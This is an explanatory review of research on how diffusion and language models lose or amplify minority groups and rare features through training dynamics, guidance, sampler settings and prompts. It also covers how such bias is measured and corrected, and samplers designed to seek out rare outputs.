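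Guidance deliberately changes the sampling process. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses the effects of guidance when the images that fit a prompt form several modes. Early on, guidance moves every image faster towards the weighted average of the modes, which favours the larger ones. In the middle stage, images heading for a dominant mode reach it faster. Some starting points still lead to the weaker modes however strong the guidance is, but fewer images can reach them. In the last stage, guidance pulls the images within each mode closer together, so a group can lose variety even if it keeps its share.

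### Learning where the groups are but not how large they are

Even a perfect sampler will produce the wrong proportions if the network has learned them wrongly, and proportions are hard to learn from the score because it depends very little on them. Near a mode that holds a share w of the data and is far from the others, the probability density is w·p(x), where p is the density of that mode alone. The score is the gradient of the log density, log w + log p(x). Because log w is constant, its gradient is zero, so the score near the mode is the same whether the mode holds 1% of the data or 99%.

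*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) described this blindness before diffusion models became popular. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that in mixed linear regression, a related problem, the training signal for the proportions goes to zero at any fixed noise level as the components move apart.

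Diffusion models can get around the problem because they also learn from very noisy images. Noise makes the modes overlap, and where they overlap the score depends on their shares. Dennehy and colleagues prove for two bell-shaped modes that if the training error, averaged over all noise levels, is small enough, the error in the shares must also be small. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), however, argues that training may remain insensitive to the shares overall, because it averages over many noise levels at which the modes are far apart. The disagreement is about degree, since the proof gives a weaker guarantee when only a narrow range of noise levels reveals the shares. In practice, the outcome depends on how much of the training takes place within that range.

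Klinger and colleagues studied the training process using two modes with shares of 80% and 20% and a very simple network, which they trained at one noise level at a time. At noise well below the speciation window, the network learned the direction that separates the modes, but its estimate of their shares stayed at its starting value of 50%, and more training at that level would not change it. Inside the window, the network learned both the direction and the shares.

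Their result is about single noise levels, but ordinary training covers all of them. When they trained a more standard network that way, its outputs first split almost evenly between the two modes and later converged to 80% and 20%. During the even split, the minority's share of the outputs was more than twice its share of the data. So a network that hasn't learned the proportions can over-represent the minority instead of under-representing it. The direction of the error depends on where the network starts and when training stops.

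Klinger and colleagues also tested real images of handwritten 3s and 6s, 80% of them 6s. They expected a standard diffusion model to learn the digits' shapes before their proportions. They expected flow matching, a closely related method whose training puts more weight on very noisy images, to learn both together. In fact, each method learned the shapes and proportions at about the same time. They call the comparison inconclusive and suspect that the two digits are too similar for the effect to show. Many social categories in photographs are probably no more distinct than a 3 and a 6, so the insensitivity to proportions may matter less for portraits than the theory alone suggests.

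### Which groups a network learns first

A minority fares worse when training ends before the network has learned what the group looks like. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, found that flow matching learns modes one after another and takes longer to learn the smaller ones. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore release a model that is missing the smallest modes, which they call "effective collapse". More training would fix this. But in some models that learn from a formula for the target probabilities instead of from examples, the collapsed state can be stable, in which case more training doesn't help. Their proofs cover linear models, but they saw the same order of learning in non-linear flow-matching models with unequal modes.

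Rarity also affects the noise level at which a network can detect a class at all. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. A class becomes detectable when its average image stands out from the noise in the statistics that the network learns from. For a class with share b, that happens roughly when e^(−2t)·N·b reaches 1. If b is a sizeable fraction, this gives the ordinary speciation time, t ≈ ½·log N. If b is as small as N^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, it gives

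t ≈ ((1−a)/2)·log N

If N = 10,000 and a = 0.5, the rare class makes up 1% of the data. It becomes detectable at t ≈ 2.3, compared with t ≈ 4.6 for a common class. This means that the multiplier on the clean image in the noising recipe has to reach 0.1 for the rare class but only 0.01 for the common one. By the time the rare class becomes detectable, generation is well past the point at which images usually settle into the common modes, so plausibly few could still end up in the rare one.

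Rearranging the formula shows that the delay is ½·log(1/b), whatever the size of the image. The delay is 1.15 for a 10% class, 2.3 for a 1% class and 3.5 for a 0.1% class. These figures leave out constants that could be about as large as 1, so they are better for comparing classes than for predicting when a particular class will appear.

Nicoletti and colleagues found that the order in which a network learned classes depended less on rarity than on variance, meaning how much the images within a class differ from one another. The network learned varied classes before uniform ones, though a strong imbalance in numbers could reverse that order. Two equally rare groups might therefore fare quite differently, so counting each group's training images is not enough to predict which one a model will under-represent.

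When a class had fewer examples, the network also took longer to learn it well enough to produce new examples, and started copying the training images sooner. The useful period between these two points is therefore shorter for a rare class. A developer who stops training at the best moment for the majority may stop too early for one minority and too late for another. Changing the mix of training data doesn't fully solve this, because a mix that brings the classes' learning times closer together pushes the times at which copying starts further apart, and vice versa.

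To test the theory, they trained ordinary diffusion models on pairs of classes from Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Sneakers, the least varied class, made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each training set. In the two pairs shown in detail, sneakers with coats and sneakers with bags, the model began to copy the more varied class first. Across the nine possible partners, the gap tended to grow with the partner's variance. This supports the prediction about variance, but they measured copying rather than how often a model draws a rare class, and no class made up less than a quarter of the data.

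*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains the delay in terms of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. A small group contributes little to that average, so at first the network learns almost as if the group did not exist. In the paper's simplest example, the majority pulls a single weight towards 0, and the minority pulls it towards a value c with a hundredth of the strength. The best compromise is about 0.0099c, which is very close to 0. With a typical step size and a start at −2c, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0, then about 230 more to cover nine-tenths of the remaining distance. Those extra steps would look pointless to anyone watching the average error, but they are the ones in which the weight moves from the majority's value towards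 the minority's.

Their experiments used classifiers, not generative models. In one, they cut a CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 images to 50 and left the other nine unchanged. A standard classifier got almost none of the rare class right for about the first 60 passes through the data. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, it needed nearly three times as much training as it had already had to reach 90% on the rare class. For a larger network, the additional training was about one and a half times the initial amount. A diffusion model's network also learns by reducing an average error, so the same arithmetic should apply to it, but the proofs and experiments don't establish how long the delay would be.

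### What a sampler can repair

The output of a model can be written as a weighted sum over groups:

q(x) = w_1·q_1(x) + w_2·q_2(x) + …

Here w_k is the share of outputs that show group k, and q_k describes what those outputs look like. A program can produce target shares v_k by drawing from the model and keeping pictures of group k with a probability proportional to v_k/w_k. This works for any target as long as w_k is above zero for every group the target includes, so it can't add a group that the network never learned and so never produces. It also doesn't change q_k, so if the model's pictures of a group are crude, stereotyped or copied, raising the group's share only makes such pictures more common.

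The example with +1 and −1 shows how little separates a wrong proportion from a right one. Its denoised estimate can be written as

E[x_0 | x_t] = tanh(√α_t·x_t/(1−α_t) + h), with h = ½·log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1

The shares enter the formula only through h, and the positions +1 and −1 are built into the rest of it. If a sampler changes h from 1.1 to 0 at every step, the outputs split evenly between +1 and −1, though the underlying model hasn't changed. If the network had never learned the position −1, changing h would not produce outputs there.

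Nobody can pick out and adjust a single number like h inside a real network, but guidance from a classifier can have a similar effect. Khilar used it to steer EDM towards the right class proportions on CIFAR-10. The times at which the model committed to classes then matched the training data, and the standard measure of image quality did not get worse. DDPM, an older model, had the additional fault of committing to classes about 20% too late, which was unrelated to class proportions.

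This is good evidence that some errors in a trained model are errors of proportion and that a sampler can correct them. But CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because it has equal numbers of each class, so the model had plenty of examples of all ten. The test also measured only which class each image resembled. It could detect a class whose images had become too typical, but not errors in texture or style within a class, which could include stereotypes. Outside such experiments, the theory has mostly been worked out for bell-shaped modes and very simple networks, whereas people in photographs belong to many overlapping groups, and a face with glasses differs from one without in only a small part of the picture.

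It can also be hard to tell whether the network has failed to learn a group or the sampler isn't reaching it. Even a perfect network may never produce the minority if the sampler's steps are too coarse, and smaller steps would then bring it back. So it makes sense to test a model with small steps and no guidance before deciding that it needs retraining. Even then, a group's absence proves little unless the sample is large. If none of 10,000 pictures shows a group, its share of the model's output could still be as high as 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

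When a group is present but rare, the simplest repair is rejection sampling, in which the program generates pictures as usual and discards some of the majority. Suppose a minority appears in 1% of outputs and the target is an equal split. The program keeps every minority picture and one in 99 of the rest. From 9,900 draws it keeps 99 of each kind, or 198 in total, so each picture kept takes 50 draws. In general, the number of draws per picture kept is the minority's target share divided by its current share, so a target of 10% would take only ten. With a fast sampler that uses 20 steps per picture, an equal split takes 1,000 steps for each picture kept.

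The calculation assumes that the program can tell which pictures show the minority. Suppose its classifier mislabels 1% of each group. It would correctly label about 98 minority pictures among the same 9,900 draws, but it would also label about 98 of the 9,801 majority pictures as minority. Half of the pictures labeled as minority would be mislabeled, so a set that appeared evenly split would really be about 25% minority.

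Guidance avoids most of the wasted draws by steering an image before its content is settled, but at that stage the classifier has to work from an image that is still mostly noise. Khilar trained a classifier for noisy CIFAR-10 images that was right 85% of the time on nearly clean images and 34% of the time at the highest noise level reported. Steering can work with a classifier that is often wrong if its probabilities are right on average. Those probabilities are hardest to get right for a group with few labelled examples.

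## Controlled experiments on where minority features are lost

A rare feature can disappear because of the data, the network, the sampler or the prompt. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed, but first they need a reliable way to count the feature.

### Counting a feature

Researchers usually generate a set of images, have a classifier or human annotators label which ones show the feature, and report the share with a confidence interval. If 100 of 1,000 faces have glasses, the share is 10% and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%. With the same share of 10,000 faces, it would run from 9.4% to 10.6%.

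That interval only allows for chance in which images the model happened to produce. Classifier mistakes are a separate error, and generating more images doesn't remove it. Suppose the true share is 10%, and the classifier recognises 95% of the faces with glasses but also sees glasses on 5% of the faces without them. It will report

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

or 14%. Most of the error comes from the false positives, because bare faces outnumber the others nine to one. With 10,000 images the interval would be roughly 13.3% to 14.7%, so the larger sample makes a wrong answer look precise.

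The two error rates are enough to correct the estimate: (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) developed a fuller version of this correction in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* and tested it on hand-labelled images, including about 9,000 from each of two GANs. For one GAN, the share estimated with a gender classifier of about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction cut this error to 0.62%. Some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the uncorrected measurement error.

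Classifier errors distort comparisons between two samplers less. If a new sampler doubles the true share from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises from 14% to 23%, which is 9 points instead of 10. But this assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on both sets of images, and a sampler that produces cruder images could easily change that rate.

### Comparing one study with another

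Vladimirova and colleagues warn that fairness results are often not comparable. To demonstrate the problem, they had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four types of prompt. For the worst-affected group in each type, the rate of stereotyped keywords was 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants, 23% in story continuations, 13% in notes on workplace incidents and 4% in personnel memos.

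An auditor who flags anything above 5% would therefore fail the model on stories but not on memos. Each rate comes from 200 outputs, so the gap between 4% and 6.5% is 8 outputs versus 13 and could be chance. The gap between 4% and 23% is far too large to be chance. When the audit was repeated with the same prompts and new random seeds, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

Their remedy is the Fairness Card, a standard form to accompany a model, a deployed system or a paper that claims a fairness improvement. It would list:

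- the version of the model or system, its intended uses, and the harms and groups the evaluators considered
- the prompts, sampler settings, random seeds and number of outputs
- the treatment of refusals, the scoring method and any pass mark
- the corrections applied, what they cost, and plans for monitoring after release

Academic papers could use a shorter version of the card. The proposal concedes that a company could fill in the card honestly after choosing flattering prompts, and that the card doesn't settle which groups or harms should count. The card also requires the name of the scoring model but not its error rates, which a reader would need to turn 14% back into 10%.

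### Changing only the sampler

Roos and colleagues measured bias as ρ, the share of images in which two linked features appear in their usual combination. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, most of the "young" people are women and most of the "old" people are men, so ρ is the share of images showing young women or old men. A higher ρ means the unusual combinations are rarer.

| Training data | Linked features | ρ in the training data |
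|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Handwritten digit and background colour | Set by the researchers, often 0.9 |
| Multi-Color MNIST | Digit and two background colours | 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.99 and 0.9 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.95 or 0.995 (the paper gives both) |
| LAION-5B, through Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "Lawyer" and gender | Not estimated |

The first setting they examined was the strength of classifier-free guidance, the common form that compares estimates made with and without the prompt. Developers prepare for it by training one network both ways, and the sampler then computes

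guided score = s(x, y) + w·[s(x, y) − s(x)]

Here s(x, y) is the score for image x given the prompt y, s(x) is the score with no prompt, and w is the guidance scale. The term in brackets points towards images that are easier to recognise as y.

A simplified calculation shows why this affects a minority. In an ideal case, guidance multiplies each image's probability by p(y|x)^w, where p(y|x) is the probability of the prompt given the image. Suppose half the faces in a dataset are young and half are old, 90% of the young ones are women and 90% of the old ones are men. Without guidance, a prompt for young faces produces nine women for every man. A woman's face is also nine times as likely as a man's to be young, so setting w to 1 raises the odds to 81 to one, and the share of men falls from 10% to 1.2%. Real guided samplers follow this formula only loosely, but the experiments agree with its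 direction. With low guidance and fewer steps, ρ could fall below its value in the training data, and with high guidance it rose above that value.

The same calculation implies that guidance exaggerates whatever sets the prompt apart from the average picture, rather than working against rare features as such. If women were 40% of a model's doctors but only 30% of all the people it draws, guidance would raise their share of the doctors. In Roos and colleagues' experiment with the ten coloured digits, the usual background for a nine was grey, which lies in the middle of the range of colours. Strong guidance pushed every image away from grey, so the majority colour for nines vanished, and the team switched to a version with two digits and two colours.

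**Number of steps.** With few steps, ρ on the coloured digits was lower than in the training data, and with many steps it was higher. In one test, changing nothing but the number of steps moved ρ from 0.46 to 0.74, although the digits looked about equally good. (The paper labels the training ratio for that test 0.995, which is hard to square with its description of the higher values as amplification.)

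Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same trend for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased, ρ rose from 0.949 to 0.987, so the share of women among the lawyers fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. An automatic image-quality score levelled off early, while ρ kept rising.

The 6-step setting kept 5,990 usable images and the 250-step setting 673. If the highest ρ came from the 250-step images, it rests on about nine pictures of women, and the interval for their share runs from about 0.6% to 2.5%. That is still well below 5.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Labeling errors are a bigger concern, because Roos and colleagues used an image-reading model, LLaVA, to classify each person as male or not. If LLaVA mislabeled even 1% of the men as women, most of the 1.3% labeled as women would be men, and it might make more errors on the cruder pictures that few steps produce.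 It is partly reassuring that its gender labels stayed accurate when Roos and colleagues added noise to real photographs.

Roos and colleagues expected the fresh noise that many samplers add between steps to increase the number of rare images, but on the digits more noise meant a higher ρ. The noise mattered only midway through sampling, around when the background colour was being settled, which fits the theory that an image's group is decided during a short window.

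They suggest that noise moves images from one path to another, and that most paths lead to the majority. This cannot be the whole explanation. If the minority is a tenth of the images, each minority image is more likely to switch groups than each majority image. But there are nine times as many majority images, and with an accurate network and small enough steps, equal numbers switch in each direction. So noise can amplify a bias only if the network's estimates or the sampler's steps are already wrong. The explanation also doesn't cover Stable Diffusion, where ρ changed with the number of steps even when the sampler added no noise.

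They propose that numerical error explains the effect of the number of steps. A few large steps push the early image off the path implied by the network's estimates, and later steps bring it back to a realistic image, but sometimes one of a rarer kind. They argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one it would produce if the sampler solved the equations exactly, which in practice means using very many steps. On that view, the share of women among lawyers that Stable Diffusion learned is closer to 1.3% than 5.1%, and the apparent debiasing at few steps is a side effect of numerical error.

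This standard is sensible, but it gives a single answer only if the network is accurate. With an imperfect network, samplers with and without added noise can produce different minority shares however small the steps are. The error from large steps doesn't always help the minority either. Aranguri and colleagues proved that a few large steps can eliminate a minority, and Khilar found that coarse steps increased class imbalance. A developer who cuts the number of steps to help a minority therefore needs to count how often it appears in the samples.

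The paper's text and one of its graphs give ρ in BFFHQ as 0.95, while two other graphs give 0.995. *BiaSwap* (2021) introduced the dataset with 19,200 training photographs, and *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) reports that 0.5% of them show an unusual combination of features. The standard ratio is therefore 0.995, which leaves about 96 exceptions, where 0.95 would leave 960. Either 0.95 is an error or some tests used a less skewed version of the dataset. The trends with guidance and number of steps hold either way. But a measured ρ of 0.97 would be amplification if the training ratio were 0.95 and reduction if it were 0.995, so the paper's claims about which occurred on BFFHQ are less secure.

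### Changing the network

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues trained diffusion models of different depths on CelebA and generated 10,000 faces without prompts (*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, 2025). Men made up 41.68% of the training faces, compared with 40.33% of the faces generated by a network with two encoding blocks (the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form), 37.22% with four blocks and 28.85% with six. A two-block network with about as many weights as the six-block one produced 40.85% men, so size alone doesn't explain the loss. Tests with handwritten sixes and nines showed the same pattern at four levels of imbalance.

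Their explanation is that deeper networks merge neighbouring training examples into one blurred memory that resembles the local majority. Suppose 10% of examples belong to a minority and are scattered at random. If each group of four neighbours is replaced by whichever kind is more common, with ties split evenly, the minority's share falls to under 3%. Real minority images tend to cluster together, which would protect them, so this calculation illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that trained networks behave this way. Deeper networks might also need more training to get the proportions right, and controlling for size cannot rule this out.

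The deeper models generated fewer men, but their images scored as more varied on a standard measure of visual difference. A developer who relied on a general diversity score would have chosen the most biased model. This loss is in the weights, so a sampler has to compensate for it rather than fix a sampling mistake.

### Changing the prompt

Seshadri and colleagues kept the model the same and changed which training captions they compared it with. They defined amplification as how much further the output is from an even split than the training images are:

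amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The difference |G − 50| − |T − 50| measures how much further the generated images are from an even gender split than the training images, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, G is 10 and T is 25, so the difference is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

Leaving out captions that mentioned gender lowered the average gap over 62 occupations from 12.57 points to 8.66. Choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts lowered it to 6.76 when done alone, and the two changes together lowered it to 4.35. Wording matters partly because it changes what a picture is about. For example, captions with the word "president" included the heads of companies and associations, while the model mostly drew heads of state. The remaining gap depended heavily on the prompt, at 1.11 points for "A photo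 of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

The lowest figure in the study, 0.68 points when the captions themselves served as prompts, understates the model's amplification because almost 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and the model followed that instruction about 98% of the time. With captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.05 points. That is still small, but a user who types "engineer" still gets a woman in one image out of ten.

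### Changing the training method

Rarity is the obvious possible explanation when a model draws a feature badly. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested this explanation under differential privacy, a training method that limits each photograph's influence on the model by capping its contribution and adding noise to the total. Features that appear in few photographs should be the first to be lost in that noise.

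The researchers trained image generators with no, moderate and strong privacy protection on CelebA and on FairFace, a set of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They then trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real ones. The generated sets had the same mix of labels as the originals, so the experiment measured how well the generators drew each feature, not how often.

On FairFace with moderate privacy, classifier scores fell more for rarer groups, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and the loss in score. On CelebA there was almost no relationship (−0.08). Strong privacy produced no clear relationship on either dataset, but this is weak evidence against an effect of rarity. The FairFace classifiers then scored 0.514, where guessing scores 0.5, so almost every feature had been lost and there was little difference between groups left for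 rarity to explain.

Some of the paper's exceptions are weaker than others. It lists eyeglasses among the fairly common CelebA features that deteriorated badly, although only 6.5% of the faces wear them. Latino and Hispanic faces lost more than 20% of their score despite making up over 15% of FairFace, but the overall score fell by about 32%. Smiling is a better example because it is common in CelebA and also deteriorated. The researchers suspect that features confined to a small part of the face give the network less information once noise is added. That would apply to glasses, a common test feature in sampler research, so a gain on glasses may not carry over to a group that is equally rare but visible across the whole picture.

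### Language models

The effect of the sampler is easier to isolate in an ordinary language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a probability, so researchers can see the probabilities it has learned before the sampler changes them. The two most common sampler settings are temperature and top-p. As *MAGA-Bench* (2026) defines them, temperature divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Top-p keeps the smallest set of candidates whose combined probability passes a threshold and discards the rest.

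Suppose a sentence about a surgeon reaches a pronoun, and the model gives "he" 0.92, "she" 0.06 and "they" 0.02.

| Sampler setting | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probabilities | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

"He" alone exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so top-p removes both "she" and "they". Temperature cuts "she" to a third of its original share and "they" to a fifth, so the rarest option loses the largest proportion. Neither setting changes the model's weights, so turning both off would restore the original 6% for "she" and 2% for "they".

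Raising the temperature above 1 should make rare options more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 language models and found that valid but unlikely tokens are ranked among invalid ones. A rank-based cutoff strict enough to exclude the nonsense therefore also excludes many good options that the model could have produced, and the losses multiply over a long text. When the researchers used a judge to admit only valid tokens at the first two steps, a score for variety of meaning rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff rule.

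Studies have found different effects of temperature on social bias. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the rate of biased code from about 0.51 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly affected Qwen3-8B, a model with built-in reasoning. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias across four models. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used statements about Nepali society, found that agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. More random answers might move closer to an even split between agreeing and disagreeing, which would raise agreement without making the model more prejudiced. These studies measure biased content, which a change in temperature could reduce without making any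 group appear more often.

Much of the narrowing happens before sampling. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with the base models they were trained from. When asked to answer surveys as many different people, the instruction-tuned models tended to give the same answer each time, and this tendency grew with each stage of instruction tuning. Yet the same models could describe the spread of answers, and asking for the whole distribution in one request more than halved the error against real survey data. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) similarly concludes, from about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, that the models can produce unusual poems but seldom do.

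Several prompting methods exploit this gap. Verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did no better than a plain request for many answers. On questions with known sets of answers, GPT-4o produced 93% of the answers in up to 100 responses to the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Coverage also doesn't measure whether each answer appears in the right proportion.

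The clearest evidence separating the model's effect from the sampler's comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model gives each pronoun before any blanks are filled with the pronouns in its finished stories. LLaDA, one such model, gave a 66% probability that a story's manager would be a woman, but with its usual sampler, women were the managers in 21% of the stories.

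Two faults in the sampler contributed to differences like this. At each step it draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities, so it often discards an unlikely pronoun. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier option by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. But women were the likelier option for managers, so this fault alone would have raised their share. The other fault is the order of writing. The sampler fills in the most probable words first, and these tend to suit a male character, which makes a male pronoun more likely when the sampler fills it in later. Developers choose the number of tokens written per step for speed, but it also affected the protagonists' gender. On prompts where the model's own probabilities were roughly balanced, men were 55% of the protagonists when LLaDA wrote one token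 per step and 80% when it wrote four.

Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. Prompts did, but they caused other problems. Telling the model not to infer gender from the occupation left the character's gender unstated in about half the stories. Naming the gender in the prompt gave an almost exactly even split, but the writing became less fluent, and the share of stories that treated the character's gender as remarkable rose from under 0.5% to about 3%. A sampler that chose the pronoun before anything else avoided both side effects.

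Changing the sampler helped much less when the model hadn't learned the feature well. Che and colleagues also gave LLaDA texts about people who use the pronoun "xe". The model's own probabilities implied that 96% of its pronouns for them would be wrong, and in sampled text 95% were. Writing the correct pronoun into the first mention reduced the error rate to 58%.

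## Experiments with samplers that seek out rare outputs

Several research teams have built samplers that produce unusual images more often without anyone naming a group or feature to look for. Most of these samplers steer generation towards images that score high on a numerical measure of unusualness. This has the advantage that nobody has to label people by race or disability, but what counts as a minority then depends entirely on the sampler's definition of "unusual".

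### Steering with a separate classifier

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) built an early sampler of this kind. They measured rarity using the features that an image classifier extracts, because the generator's own estimate of an image's probability agreed poorly with other measures of rarity. For each class, such as bald eagles, they fitted a bell curve to the features of the training images. They counted an image as unusual if its features lay far from the center of the curve for its class.

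Steering hard towards unusual images produced bad ones, because a badly drawn image is also unusual. The sampler therefore adds two terms at each step. One pushes the image towards a higher rarity score. The other comes from a second classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones, and pushes the image back towards realism. In the rarest of three score ranges, the sampler took 2.8 days on one processor to make 5,000 images, while rejection sampling took 16.8 days.

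Sehwag and colleagues found that the sampler sometimes reached a high rarity score by changing the colours, zoom, viewpoint or background. They also found that ordinary sampling matched the real images' spread of rarity quite closely. On their data, then, the sampler was making unusual images more common than they are in the data, rather than undoing bias amplification.

Their method needs images sorted into classes. Um and colleagues designed minority guidance for collections with no labels at all. It has four steps:

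1. Add heavy noise to each training image, use Tweedie's formula once to estimate the clean image, and measure how far the estimate is from the original. This distance is the image's minority score.
2. Cut the range of scores at chosen thresholds, which sorts the images into ordered bands from the most common to the rarest.
3. Train a classifier to predict an image's band from a noisy version of the image.
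4. During generation, add the classifier's pull towards a chosen band to the model's own score:

modified score = s(x_t) + w·∇ log p(band | x_t)

Here s(x_t) is the ordinary score for the noisy image x_t, w sets the strength of the pull, and ∇ gives the direction in which the chosen band becomes more probable.

The dataset of 90% +1s and 10% −1s shows why the minority score picks out rare examples. Under heavy noise, the estimate was about 0.8 whether the original number was +1 or −1. A −1 therefore scores about 1.8, its distance from the estimate, and a +1 scores about 0.2.

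The score also rises for photographs that are complicated but not necessarily rare. The highest-scoring pictures of bedrooms had extra objects and intricate details. The network loses more of a cluttered room than of a plain one when it reconstructs them from noise, and would do so even if cluttered rooms were common.

To test the sampler, Um and colleagues collected the most unusual real images and measured how far the generated images were from them. Their main measure was the clean Fréchet Inception Distance, or cFID. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the measure compares the two sets of features:

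distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The m terms are the average features of each set, the C terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. On CelebA, minority guidance cut the distance from about 75 to about 27.

The gain was smaller on a dataset of 13,640 brain-scan slices, in which the rare images showed degenerative conditions such as brain shrinkage. The distance fell from 21.7 to 19.7, and recall, which measures variety, rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

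### Steering with the generator alone

Training the extra classifier took more than 16 days on one processor for a version of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) with very small pictures. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) removed the classifier and used the generator itself to measure rarity during sampling.

At a given step, the program uses the network to estimate the clean image. It adds noise to that estimate, denoises it again and compares the two estimates. A large difference suggests that the first estimate contained something the network tends to lose, such as glasses or a hat. The program then adjusts the noisy image slightly to increase this difference.

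Computing that direction in full means working backwards through the network twice. To save time, Um and Ye treated the second estimate as fixed. In one set of tests, this cut the time per image from 2.65 seconds to 1.75, and the distance from rare real images rose only from 32.1 to 34.0. Treating the first estimate as fixed instead left the distance at 81.1, barely better than the 84.5 they measured without guidance, because the guidance works by changing the estimate that belongs to the current image. Applying the guidance only once every five steps saved more time with little loss of quality. On CelebA, self-guidance brought the distance down to 18.6.

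Self-guidance helped less with text prompts. *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (Um and Ye, 2025) introduced a version for text-to-image models called MinorityPrompt. These models turn each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. MinorityPrompt adds an invented word to the end of the prompt and adjusts only that word's numbers during generation. At intervals, the program estimates the clean image using the extended prompt, adds noise, and estimates it again using the original prompt. It then adjusts the invented word's numbers so that the two estimates differ more. This is meant to produce an image that is unusual for the user's prompt but still matches it.

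Um and Ye tested the method on 10,000 captions with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their likelihood measure, in bits per dimension, fell from 1.04 to 0.90 on version 1.5, from 1.11 to 0.91 on version 2.0, and from 0.61 to 0.55 on SDXL-Lightning, a fast version that needs only four steps. The images matched their prompts about as well as before. Density, a measure of realism, fell on all three, most sharply on SDXL-Lightning, from 0.52 to 0.39.

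Um and Ye also suggest that MinorityPrompt often counteracts demographic bias. In their example images, it made a "man" older or changed the race of a "woman" whom the ordinary sampler had drawn as white. The main paper doesn't report the share of people of each age or race in the generated images, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

In principle, measuring rarity relative to the prompt could help reduce under-representation. If nearly all of a model's doctors are men, a woman is a less probable output for "doctor", so a sampler that seeks rare outputs would tend to produce more women. It could also help where a group appears too often. With the model that drew 88% of security guards as Black, the sampler would tend to produce more guards who are not Black.

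But a person's group contributes very little to how improbable an image is. All else equal, moving from a group with a 90% share to one with a 10% share makes an image nine times less probable, a difference of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally represents a picture as 16,384 numbers before turning it into pixels. If the likelihood figures refer to those numbers, the fall from 1.04 to 0.90 amounts to roughly 2,300 bits. Nearly all of that fall must come from other features, such as busy backgrounds and intricate patterns. The sampler could produce the same fall without changing anyone's age, gender or race.

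### Changing the starting noise

All of these methods make generation slower. Um and colleagues' *Boost-and-Skip* uses no steering term and changes only how generation begins. It starts from noise with a variance γ² greater than the usual 1 and skips some of the earliest steps. The sampler then runs as usual, adding fresh noise at every step.

Neither change does much without the other. At the usual starting point, the noisy image contains almost no trace of a clean one, so the strength of the starting noise has almost no influence on the result. Skipping ahead to a less noisy stage gives it some. For data that form a single bell curve with a variance of 1, the paper's formula simplifies to

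output variance = 1 + α_t·(γ² − 1)

where α_t is the value at the step where generation starts. With γ² = 4 and α_t = 0.0001, the output variance is 1.0003, which is practically unchanged. If skipping moves the start to α_t = 0.1, the variance becomes 1.3. Outputs more than three of the original standard deviations from the average then become about three times as common, rising from 0.27% to 0.85%. Skipping with γ² = 1 has no effect at all in this example.

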